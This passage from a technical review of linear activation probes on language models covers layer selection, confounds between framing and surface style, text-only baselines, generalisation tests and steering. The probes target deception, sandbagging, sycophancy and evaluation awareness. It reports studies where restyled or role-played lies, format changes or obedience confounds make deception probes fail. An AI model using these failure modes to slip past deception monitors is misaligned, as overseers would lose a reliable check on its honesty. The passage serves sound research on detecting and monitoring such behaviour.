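| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher later found an error in how the code had split some training replies, and fixing it changed the difference to 0.395. The first column is perhaps more striking than this difference, because on the same responses the probe looks badly reversed with one pooling rule and slightly better than chance with the other.

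The cause is harder to establish. Each pooling rule had its own trained probe, so the probe changed along with the tokens. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had led to a response being labelled as sandbagging, so it is doubtful that a rewritten response is still deceptive. A score based only on which dataset a question came from reached 0.946, so the probes may have been responding to something unrelated to deception. In an exploratory run on Gemma 2 9B, the fixed sentence had almost no effect under whole-response averaging. The experiment is good evidence that a probe's AUROC means little unless it is reported with the tokens used for the score, but it is weak evidence about formatting.

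### Choosing a layer

A probe can be fitted at any layer, and researchers usually choose the layer where it is most accurate on held-out examples. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the training data into five parts, fit the probe on four, score it on the fifth and repeat until each part has been held out once. Both members of a contrast pair should stay in the same part. Bajwa and Poesio used this method to choose layer 12 of 32 for deception, 20 for high-stakes requests and 19 for sycophancy.

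The alternative is to steer at each layer and choose the one with the largest effect. Bajwa and Poesio did this too, measuring how far steering moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a transcript showed the behaviour. The best five-layer block for deception was 11 to 15, which contains the detection layer, but for the other two behaviours it was 6 to 10. A good layer for reading a property can therefore be a poor one for changing it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found a similar mismatch in components of Gemma 3 4B. Probes on the feed-forward blocks reached 97.3% accuracy, but steering those blocks against sycophancy lowered the model's answer accuracy after a user's challenge from 42.6% to 39.6%.

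Held-out accuracy is the more relevant criterion for a probe used only for measurement, but it sometimes barely differs between layers. Kumar's deception probes scored above 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of layers and above 0.996 from 30% onwards. The highest-scoring layer was 8 of 26 in one Gemma 3 model and 33 of 34 in another, which probably reflects chance more than any difference between the models. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers because a probe there might be detecting the words of the system prompt. When layers score about the same, how well their probes transfer to new data can help choose between them. In *Gotta Catch them all*, the main probing layer was 18, but a probe trained with persona prompts worked best at layer 22 on scenarios without them.

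Whatever the criterion for choosing a layer, the final test set must not be used to make the choice. Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 at each of 32 layers, and estimates from a test set with 100 responses per class have a random error of about 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 estimates will average about 0.86. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it grows as more pooling rules and penalties are tried on the same test set.

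Nguyen and colleagues' headline AUROCs are probably somewhat too high because they selected and evaluated their probes on the same benchmark. They trained 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training sets, and picked the layer with the highest AUROC for each training set. The six selected probes scored from 0.642 to 0.829. Random probes at the chosen layer scored 0.517, but the team did not search the 80 layers for the best random probes. Choosing the best layers this way is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the team also tested the probes on other datasets.

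Probes can perform well without choosing the layer in hindsight. Lee and colleagues ranked layers by cross-validation within the training data and averaged the predictions from the best five, which gave an AUROC of 0.954. The single best layer picked in hindsight gave 0.952, and the middle layer gave 0.941.

### What a more complicated probe adds

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the values in an activation. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes the activation through an intermediate layer of its own, so it can also learn combinations that a weighted sum can't capture, such as a property that is present when either of two signals is high but not when both are. Other probes combine activations from several model layers, or from many tokens and layers at once. These probes are still linear if they only take a weighted sum of all the activations.

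In the largest recent comparison, *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for statements the model should know to be false, then tested them on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. Two kinds averaged single-layer probes, one using linear probes and the other MLPs. The other two combined many tokens and layers, and one of these was a small transformer. On the larger models, the four kinds scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other, except on Kimi K3, where the two many-token probes reached 0.98, the MLPs 0.94 and the linear probes 0.89. Switching from linear probes to MLPs brought 0.05 of the 0.09 gain. The other 0.04 can't be credited to the extra tokens alone, because the many-token probes also combine layers and are built differently.

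A linear probe seems insufficient for some properties. Before running the main benchmark, Agarwal compared an MLP with a linear probe and flagged six properties in Llama and Gemma for which the MLP did better by at least 0.03. These included toxicity and deference, two of the properties closest to behavioural framings. However, the paper reports this check inconsistently, since it also lists two of the six among the properties for which the MLP did worse.

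An MLP probe's extra capacity makes its score harder to explain. A linear probe applies the same direction to every response, and each token's contribution to an average score is its own dot product. An MLP has no single direction, because the change that would raise the score most depends on the current activation, so it is harder to compare the probe with other directions or test it by steering. The extra capacity also did not protect against a model update in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), where fixed thresholds failed about as often for MLP probes as for linear ones. A compromise is to reduce the activations to a few persona coordinates and fit a linear probe on those.

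For tracking what fine-tuning changed, a fixed linear direction has a further advantage. If $\bar h$ is the average activation over a set of responses, the change in the average score is

$$\bar s_{\text{after}} - \bar s_{\text{before}} = d \cdot (\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}})$$

With a linear probe, the change in average score depends only on how far the average activation moved along $d$. With an MLP, the average score can also change because the responses' activations became more varied, even if their average stayed the same. Probabilities have a related problem even for a linear probe, because they flatten out near 0 and 1. A fall in $w \cdot h + b$ from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982, so $w \cdot h + b$ is the better quantity to track.

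The weakness of the difference in means also matters less here than in detection. In the two-dimensional example, its score mixed topic with recklessness, but if both versions of the model answer the same questions, the effect of topic largely cancels. This works only for properties that fine-tuning doesn't change. If the fine-tuned model also swears more or writes longer answers, the score may change for that reason. If training rotates the direction for recklessness itself, the old $d$ may miss part of the change.

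## Separating framing from surface style

Suppose 90% of the reckless answers in a training set are profane and 90% of the careful ones are polite. A probe trained on this set will learn a mixture of recklessness and profanity. A simple model of the activations shows how much of each the probe learns and which answers it then gets wrong.

Let $f$ stand for the framing (+1 for reckless, −1 for careful) and $g$ for the style (+1 for profane, −1 for polite). Suppose that each adds a fixed vector to the activation:

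$$h = f\,a + g\,b + \text{noise}$$

Half the answers are reckless, half are profane, and the correlation between $f$ and $g$ is $r$. The two labels then agree in a share $(1+r)/2$ of the answers, so 90% agreement means $r = 0.8$. Among the reckless answers $g$ averages $r$, and among the careful ones it averages $-r$. The average activations are therefore $a + rb$ and $-(a + rb)$, and the difference in means is

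$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = 2a + 2r\,b$$

The second term is the confound, and it doesn't shrink as the training set grows. For example, let $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 2)$, so that profanity moves the activation twice as far as recklessness does. At $r = 0.8$ the difference is (2, 3.2), which points along (0.53, 0.85). At $r = 0$ it points along (1, 0). A score above zero counts as reckless.

| Answer | Share of the set at $r=0.8$ | Activation without noise | Score, $r=0.8$ | Score, $r=0$ |
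|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless, profane | 45% | (1, 2) | +2.23 | +1 |
| Reckless, polite | 5% | (1, −2) | −1.17 | +1 |
| Careful, profane | 5% | (−1, 2) | +1.17 | −1 |
| Careful, polite | 45% | (−1, −2) | −2.23 | −1 |

The probe trained at $r = 0.8$ flags the harmless answer that swears and passes the harmful one that is polite. A weaker correlation can cause the same errors. When $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, the errors begin once $r$ exceeds $|a|^2/|b|^2$, which is 0.25 here. At that threshold, the labels agree in only 62.5% of the answers.

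An ordinary held-out test would favour the confounded probe, even though it is less reliable. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each entry, that probe classifies 90% of new answers from the same mixture correctly, compared with 84% for the probe trained at $r = 0$. It scores higher because profanity tends to accompany recklessness in this mixture. If profanity becomes equally common in both framings, the confounded probe's accuracy falls to 55%, while the other's stays at 84%. Fine-tuning can cause this kind of change, for example by teaching a model to swear in its helpful answers.

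Adjusting for the covariance within each class, as in the previous section, helps when the noise is small. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the careful, profane answer scores −0.51 on the adjusted direction, which is correct. With a standard deviation of 1, it scores +0.26, which is wrong again.

At $r = 1$, no method can separate the two properties from the data alone. Every activation is then $f(a + b)$ plus noise, so the data determine only the sum of $a$ and $b$. If the first entry reflected profanity and the second recklessness, the training set would be the same.

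### Crossing every framing with every style

The most direct remedy is to make $r$ zero with a crossed design, in which every framing appears equally often in every style, as in the four heater answers. With 500 questions, two framings and four styles, this requires 4,000 responses. Researchers can write each answer once and have a language model rewrite it in each style.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared a crossed set of prompts with the usual kind. Each prompt was labelled by whether it came from an evaluation or from someone using the model. Earlier probes for this distinction, including those of Nguyen and colleagues, were trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, so the label and the format coincided. Devbunova added the two missing combinations, evaluation prompts in chat format and user prompts in benchmark format, and fitted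 logistic probes to Llama 3.1 8B. The percentages are the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Usual training | Crossed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests to ChatGPT | Use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
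| The same requests, rewritten | Use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual training is the $r = 1$ case, where the model above predicts that the probe will track whichever property has the larger effect on the activations. Here that property was the format. The template, such as a question with four lettered options, was the part of the format that mattered, since rewriting the chat requests in an academic tone without a template had almost no effect. Length is an unlikely explanation because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the chat requests.

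The crossed probe's success is harder to interpret. The design separated context from format but not from source, because all the "use" prompts began as ChatGPT requests and all the "evaluation" prompts came from other datasets. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise the subjects that people raise with ChatGPT. The opening line of a dialogue is also a doubtful example of an evaluation, and Devbunova calls it an approximation.

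Rewriting adds artefacts. In Devbunova's first version, the rewriting model sometimes filled in answers as well as questions, and the usual probe flagged 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe flagged 94% to 95%. Rewriting responses can also change their framing. For example, a model asked to make a warning sound casual may also make it less firm. Researchers can use a judge model to score the framing before and after rewriting, then drop the pairs in which it changed. They should also have the same model rewrite every response, including those already in the right style, or the probe may learn to recognise the rewriter.

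A crossed design covers only the styles it includes. It also discards useful evidence, because a probe that ignores profanity will be less accurate on a population in which reckless answers contain more of it. That loss of accuracy is acceptable when the goal is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

### Measuring the style and subtracting it

When researchers lack the resources to build a crossed set, they can train a second probe to predict the style and compare the two scores. If the recklessness score rises after fine-tuning while the profanity score stays level, profanity probably didn't cause the increase. Nghiem and colleagues' comparison set of humour, warmth, verbosity and formality allows a similar check during training.

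To separate framing from surface style, researchers need to know which styles to measure. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) describes a way to find them without labels. The method samples 30 answers to the same prompt, finds the main directions in which their activations differ, and has a judge model name those directions. In a small Qwen model, 72.8% of the directions matched a stylistic request from one of eight human annotators, and together they covered fewer than half of the requests (43.6%). The same procedure on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the finished text, mostly found differences in length and shared vocabulary. Of those directions, 38.4% matched a request, and together they covered 21.2% of the requests.

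A style probe can also pick up more than style. *Style or Content?* (2026) proposes testing whether a style classifier's internal representation of a passage can be used to find the same passage in another style. If it can, the classifier has retained content along with style. A simpler equivalent for a linear probe is to check the average profanity score on balanced data, which should be the same for reckless and careful answers.

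A more drastic step is to delete the style from the activations before fitting the framing probe. If $s$ is the style direction with length 1, the adjusted activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot s)\,s$$

Deleting the style direction works well if that direction comes from balanced data. If it comes from the same correlated set as the framing probe, it also contains some of the framing. In the example at $r = 0.8$, the difference between the average profane and polite activations is $2b + 2r\,a = (1.6, 4)$. Deleting that direction leaves all four kinds of answer on the correct side of zero, but the reckless, profane ones, which make up 90% of the reckless class, now score only 0.19, so a little noise would hide them. Deleting even a perfect style direction removes some of the framing unless the two directions are perpendicular. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, 80% of the framing's effect remains.

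At $r = 1$ the deletion removes everything, so the result is easy to misread. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using 250 questions of each type, with a separate benchmark for each. The probe reached 100% accuracy. The team then predicted the activations from benchmark identity, number of answer options and response length, and kept only the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

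Neither the probe's 100% accuracy nor its 33.5% accuracy after subtracting what the benchmark predicts is evidence about reasoning, because each reasoning type corresponded to exactly one benchmark. The subtraction gives all three types practically the same average activation, so a linear probe would have found almost nothing whether or not the model represents reasoning types. The model's written reasoning is better evidence for the team's conclusion, since it matched the expected type only 42.5% of the time.

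### What a text-only classifier can rule out

If a classifier that sees only the words does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the activations add information. The usual baseline is a logistic regression that predicts the label from TF-IDF features, which measure how often a text uses each word or short phrase and give more weight to those that are rare in the collection. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this comparison into a rule by subtracting the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's accuracy at its best layer and counting only the remainder as information from inside the model. The rule slightly favours the probe, which is tried at every layer.

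Word counts alone are a weak baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes that detect who wrote a text with four baselines. Two count words and short strings of characters, one uses 14 statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and one is a probe on the average input embedding.

How much activations improve on TF-IDF depends on the property being detected. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that TF-IDF detected sycophantic answers from Gemma 3 12B with an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. For Llama 3.1 8B, TF-IDF scored 0.88 and 0.84, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF reached 0.904 on toxicity but 0.83 on sentiment, compared with 0.97 for activations, because it can't handle sarcasm or a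 phrase like "not bad".

The gap between probes and text-only baselines can also be much larger. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) responds to a published claim that phrase counts detect malicious inputs about as well as probes do, but it tests its probes on a different task, finding unsafe items that a safety classifier missed. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29.1% to 80.6% of these items. A text-only control caught 6.6% to 55.8% and was at least 21.6 points behind in every combination. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. When a probe is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, the baseline should be too, since word counts often look strongest on the dataset they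 come from.

A hostility probe may detect more than hostile words even if it scores no better than a word counter. Hostile answers naturally contain hostile words, so even a perfect probe may agree with the word counter on nearly all of them. Testing both on hostile answers written in polite language would distinguish them.

A forum post, *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, tries to go further by keeping the format constant. The author instructed Llama 3.2 3B to treat each topic in one of five ways, such as by analogy or through Socratic questioning, and to write flowing prose every time. A classifier used several kinds of internal measurement, and the most useful were measurements of attention and of the stored results that later tokens draw on. On topics it had not seen, it identified which of the five ways the model had used about 70% of the time,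 against 20% for guessing. It recognised about 65% of the Socratic answers, compared with 45% for TF-IDF and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, which read only the text.

There were only 18 Socratic answers, so the difference between the classifier and Claude is about seven texts. Over all five modes, TF-IDF came within two percentage points of the classifier. It did better on the contrastive answers (95% against 60%) because they contained phrases like "in contrast", so the instruction to write prose had not made the wording uniform. In a later comparison TF-IDF scored 14%, but its test score was 86 points below its training score, so it had evidently memorised its examples. Linear methods failed to separate the modes. The experiment covers one small model and concerns ways of reasoning rather than stances towards a user, so it is at most weak evidence that activations can distinguish responses that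 look alike.

### Restyled lies

A probe that beats a text-only baseline may still depend on style. In Kumar's deception data, the TF-IDF baseline scored at most about 0.56 on each of the four Gemma 3 models, while the probes scored at least 0.998. The training pairs were neutral in style. Kumar then had the models give 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot, a poet and a formal academic.

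The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for the 4-billion, 0.609 for the 12-billion and 0.485 for the 27-billion. Kumar attributes the drop with size to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which disturbs the activations more.

To see whether more varied training data would help, Kumar added answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) and tested the new probes on the other four. The new probes averaged 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion one. Kumar concludes that the collapse came from narrow training data rather than a limit on what the activations contain.

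That conclusion needs a correction, because the 27-billion-parameter experiment also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. Kumar reports how a probe with the old, neutral training data did at the new layer:

| Unseen style | Neutral training, layer 27 | Neutral training, layer 34 | Four styles added, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
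| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer, before any styled answers were added to the probe's training set. Adding them helped mainly with sarcasm and Shakespearean English. The experiment shows that a probe with a nearly perfect score can fail completely when the style changes, and that probes on two layers with similar scores on clean data can perform very differently on restyled answers. A few restyled examples are therefore useful for choosing the layer as well as for training.

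It is also unclear what the improved probe detects. When a model was instructed to lie but answered correctly, Kumar's original probes flagged the answer as readily as they flagged actual lies. Training on more styles may just produce a probe that detects the instruction to lie in any style, and Kumar considers this the more likely explanation.

### Lying and acting

Sarcasm was the hardest of the unseen styles, and it is also the least purely stylistic, because a sarcastic falsehood isn't meant to mislead anyone. A deception probe that flags one may be failing to separate two framings, which restyling would not fix.

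Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used this difference to test two deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B, one on instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other on role-played scenarios. They collected responses that were often false but not deceptive. In one set, the model played a game of giving only wrong answers. In another, it played an actor rehearsing a scene and recited a student's made-up excuse. In other sets, it translated or paraphrased someone else's lie.

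Both probes falsely flagged 87% to 100% of the sarcastic answers, the answers in the wrong-answer game and the recitals, but less than 36% of the translations and paraphrases. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other probe flagged 4%.

The recital is the clearest case, since the actor's line can match the liar's word for word and only the situation differs. The low rates are limited reassurance, because the probes may have responded to a change of language or to the assistant's ordinary voice. A translation is in Spanish, and the paraphrases can open with the assistant announcing a paraphrase. A similar set with an alien persona also had low rates, but in the published example the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country. All the test responses were honest by design, so the experiment measures false positive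 rates at one threshold but doesn't show whether real lies would have scored higher than these responses.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did compare true answers with false ones. They gave three models 15 personas who reject basic facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. The resulting 8,916 responses pair each persona's false answer with a true answer from the normal assistant. The first author checked them by hand.

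In this form the system prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows "You are a helpful assistant." The team therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the persona prompt. They also built three sets in which truth conflicts with another property. In the obedience set, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is true but disobedient, and "[11]", which is false but obedient.

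The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. It covers eight earlier probes, the team's chat adaptation of one of them, and the team's own.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format (adapted) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
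| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
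| The team's own training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two probes that scored well with separate prompts ranked the answers worse than chance once the prompt was the same. This fits the explanation that they relied on the prompt, because the probe trained on different replies to one prompt, which could not have learned to do so, hardly changed. On the obedience set, all but one of the earlier probes gave the higher truth scores mostly to the false, obedient answers, but the exception ranked answers backwards on most of the personas and on another of the three sets.

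Obedience is a stance towards the task rather than a feature of the wording, so these probes had failed to separate two framings. The remedy is again to cross the two factors, with a second framing in place of style. The team trained a logistic probe on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols, and in a third of the examples the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, which made the true answer both disobedient and improbable. The team acknowledges that the probe's perfect score on the obedience set is expected, because the training data targeted that confound. Its 0.976 on personas is stronger evidence, since its training data included none of them. Its score never fell below 0.900 across the three models and both prompt arrangements.

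Other confounds probably remain untested. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special sets but scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so something else must have caused the low score.

The two studies also disagree about which falsehoods count as lies. Gupta and colleagues label a falsehood told in a game as honest, because nobody is trying to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues label a flat-earther's falsehood as a lie, because it contradicts what the normal assistant would say and because a user might believe it. A probe that met one standard would fail the other on many of the same responses, so whoever trains it has to choose a standard first and then include acted examples labelled to match.

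For a recklessness probe, the label for role-played advice depends on whether the user asked for the role-play. Dangerous advice from a character in a story the user requested belongs with the careful examples, provided that nobody could mistake it for guidance. But if a user asks about a frayed cord and a fine-tuned model plays a reckless mechanic without being asked to, the answer belongs with the reckless examples, because the user faces the same fire risk as with sincere bad advice.

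## Testing whether a probe generalises and whether the model uses what it reads

Suppose a recklessness probe, trained on a crossed set with acted examples labelled consistently, reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out answers. This score supports the claim that the label can be decoded, meaning that activations in this dataset contain something that separates reckless answers from careful ones. It does not support the stronger claim that the probe will work on answers from other sources. It also does not support the strongest claim, that the model's behaviour depends on the probe's direction, so that moving an activation along it would make the answer more or less reckless.

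### Whether the label can be decoded

A probe can fit almost any labels on a small training set. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each grammar probe a second, control task, in which every word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could predict these labels only by memorising words. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the grammar task. If a probe scored 97% on grammar and 95% on random labels, its grammar score would be weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

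Whole responses rarely repeat, so researchers usually shuffle the labels among the examples instead. When Bedoui and colleagues did this with their mental-health data, balanced accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. This control is much easier to pass than the original one, because shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new examples. Even a probe that memorises its training set scores about 0.5 on the test set, so a score near 0.5 mainly rules out mistakes in the evaluation code.

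Random directions and simple heuristics are more informative. Nguyen and colleagues used both for their evaluation-awareness probe. The version they chose came from a very simple dataset in which a user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, with "yes" and "no" as the paired replies. On a benchmark of test and deployment prompts, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for ranking the prompts by length, 0.598 for ranking them by number of special characters, and 0.517 for a random direction.

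The average AUROC of many random directions is close to 0.5 on any dataset, because a direction and its exact opposite have AUROCs that add up to 1 and a random draw is about equally likely to produce either. The more useful baseline is how far individual random directions stray from 0.5, which a single figure doesn't show.

Heuristic baselines also rule out only the properties they measure. Nguyen and colleagues inspected individual prompts and found that those the probe scored as tests often contained structured or formatted elements, and that some maths questions from real users also scored as tests. Counting special characters would not detect a template with four lettered options, the feature that caused errors in similar probes in Devbunova's crossed experiment. The baselines show that the probe detects more than length and punctuation, but they do not show that it detects awareness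 of being tested.

### Holding out topics and prompts

Keeping whole topics out of training is a harder test of a probe than a random split. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* with a probe for what a model prefers. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks and recorded which one it chose to complete. From these choices they computed a utility for each task, which is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. They trained a linear probe to predict this utility from the activation at the end of the task prompt.

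The tasks covered 14 topics, including maths, coding and fiction. The team trained the probe on 13 topics, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for every topic. In Gemma 3 27B, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.867 with an ordinary split and 0.834 on unseen topics. In Qwen 3.5 122B, it fell from 0.943 to 0.872. A probe that had mostly learned which topics have high utilities would have shown a much larger drop. A probe on embeddings from a separate text encoder did worse in both tests, by a wider margin on unseen topics.

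The same method works for how a prompt frames a request. Bedoui and colleagues wrote 653 requests in six versions each, one plain and five with different framings. A plain request might mention feeling emotionally unsettled. The documentation version began "Patient reports general emotional uncertainty", and the institutional version added that the conversation took place in a mental-health support setting. They trained probes on five versions and tested them on the sixth.

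The prompts vary in framing, and the label records whether the response over-interpreted the user's state. Framing and label are closely related. According to the paper's appendix, Gemma 9B over-interpreted 96% of the documentation prompts and 35% of the plain ones (the main text gives 63% for documentation). A classifier can therefore predict the label quite well just by identifying the framing, and one using word counts from the prompt reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 to 0.94. Holding out the documentation prompts removes that shortcut, because the probe never learns which label tends to go with "Patient reports".

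The probes still scored the 0.72 to 0.83 reported earlier, so they had learned something that carried over to unfamiliar wording, though how much is uncertain. The word-count figure appears to come from the ordinary split, so the performance of word counts on an unseen framing is unknown. The paper doesn't say whether a request in the test framing could appear in training under another framing. If it could, a probe might recognise requests that invite over-interpretation however the user presents them. A second analysis, which groups layers by depth, gives held-out performance of only 0.52 to 0.69, and the paper does not explain the difference. A better design would hold out both requests and framings together.

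### Moving to another dataset

A new dataset changes the topic, format, length and source of the answers at once. Bajwa and Poesio tested five probes for each of their three behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, the table shows the probe that did best on new data, which slightly overstates performance. The last two columns give the share of positive examples a probe detects when the threshold allows 1% false positives.

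| Behaviour | New data | AUROC, same source | AUROC, new data | Caught, same source | Caught, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Role-playing scenarios | 1.000 | 0.706 | – | 7.8% |
| High stakes | Real conversations | 0.993 | 0.774 | 86.2% | 5.1% |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic | 0.976 | 0.879 | 86.2% | 20.0% |

(The deception test set from the original source had too few honest examples for a 1% rate.)

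At a strict threshold, the high-stakes probe misses about 95% of the cases it was built to find, even though it looks weakened but usable when judged by AUROC. It could do even worse in deployment, because these thresholds were fitted to the new data and a deployed monitor would have to use one chosen in advance. The sycophancy probe held up best, unsurprisingly, since the arithmetic examples kept the training template.

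A possible remedy is to restrict what the probe can read. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* proposes describing each response by its position among a set of characters. For deception, the method works as follows:

1. Llama 3.2 3B plays eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker and an archivist, and its default assistant. Each answers ten questions about what to disclose, under two versions of its instructions.
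2. The researchers average the activations at layer 14 over each character's output, which gives one vector per character, and subtract the overall average.
3. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these vectors differ most. The first three, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, become the persona coordinates.
4. For a response with average activation $z$, the probe receives only the three numbers $u_1 \cdot z$, $u_2 \cdot z$ and $u_3 \cdot z$.

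A logistic probe on these numbers is still a linear probe on the original activation, because

$$w_1(u_1 \cdot z) + w_2(u_2 \cdot z) + w_3(u_3 \cdot z) = (w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + w_3u_3) \cdot z$$

The restricted probe's direction must be a combination of the three persona directions, whereas an ordinary probe can use any combination of the activation vector's roughly 3,000 entries. If a dataset's deceptive answers are longer or more formal, the restricted probe has fewer ways to use those differences.

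The study used five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, training probes on each and testing them on the others. Persona coordinates improved performance between most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes transferred badly. They reduced performance on some tests within a single dataset and on a few pairs that already transferred well. Some loss is expected, because cues specific to a dataset help on that dataset. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them until the researchers applied the projection. Coordinates built from deceptive and sycophantic characters together also helped probes transfer between the two behaviours.

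The individual gains are imprecise. Four of the five sycophancy test sets had 30 or 40 examples, and the other had 22. With 20 examples per class, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08. The researchers tried several other families of deceptive characters. If they chose the final set by its results on these datasets, the improvement would be somewhat overstated. The main results come from one small model, although an 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a broadly similar pattern.

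### When two labels part

New data exposes a shortcut only if it separates properties that occurred together in the training data. In the heater example, the user wants permission to do something dangerous, so every reckless answer says yes and every careful answer says no. If the probe had learned only to detect permission, questions about ladders or medicines would not reveal this as long as the users still wanted permission to do something dangerous. A question such as "Should I unplug it?" would reveal it, because the careful answer is yes and the faulty probe would rate that answer as more reckless than no.

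Jayabahu's game, in which a model reports a secret value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, produced exactly this kind of reversal. The probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Since the prescribed answer there is always the opposite of the truth,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

for any set of scores. The same probe is therefore an almost perfect detector of the prescribed answer, at 0.994. Jayabahu also reassigned the letters that stood for 0 and 1 on every trial, so that the probe could not succeed just by predicting the output letter.

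The equation doesn't determine which of the two labels a probe will follow. Two Llama 3.1 8B models trained on the same game, differing only in step size and batch size, gave AUROCs of 0.056 and 0.815 for the truth. The second had learned to give rivals one fixed answer whatever the value. In a simpler version of the game, Jayabahu compared two probes on the same Llama model, one fitted under the system prompt used for the test and the other under a different prompt. Both classified held-out ally trials with 100% accuracy, so further testing on allies would not have shown which to trust. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

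Fitting on both kinds of trial solves the problem only if labelled lies are available, which is unlikely if nobody has yet caught the model lying. The resulting probe may also generalise less than it appears to. The prompt stated the secret value, so the probe could have been reading a stored copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on the stated version to a reward-trained Gemma 2 model on this new version, the AUROC was 0.282. Probes fitted on the new version reached 1.000, but only from layer 24, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4.

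### Steering and ablation

A probe can pass all these tests and still read something that has no effect on the model's answers. Steering and ablation test for an effect by changing the activation. Steering adds $c$ times the probe's direction to the activation. If answers become steadily more reckless as $c$ rises and more careful as it falls, the direction can influence the behaviour. Ablation removes the direction from the activation, using the same operation that removes a style direction. If the recklessness then disappears, the model was relying on the direction.

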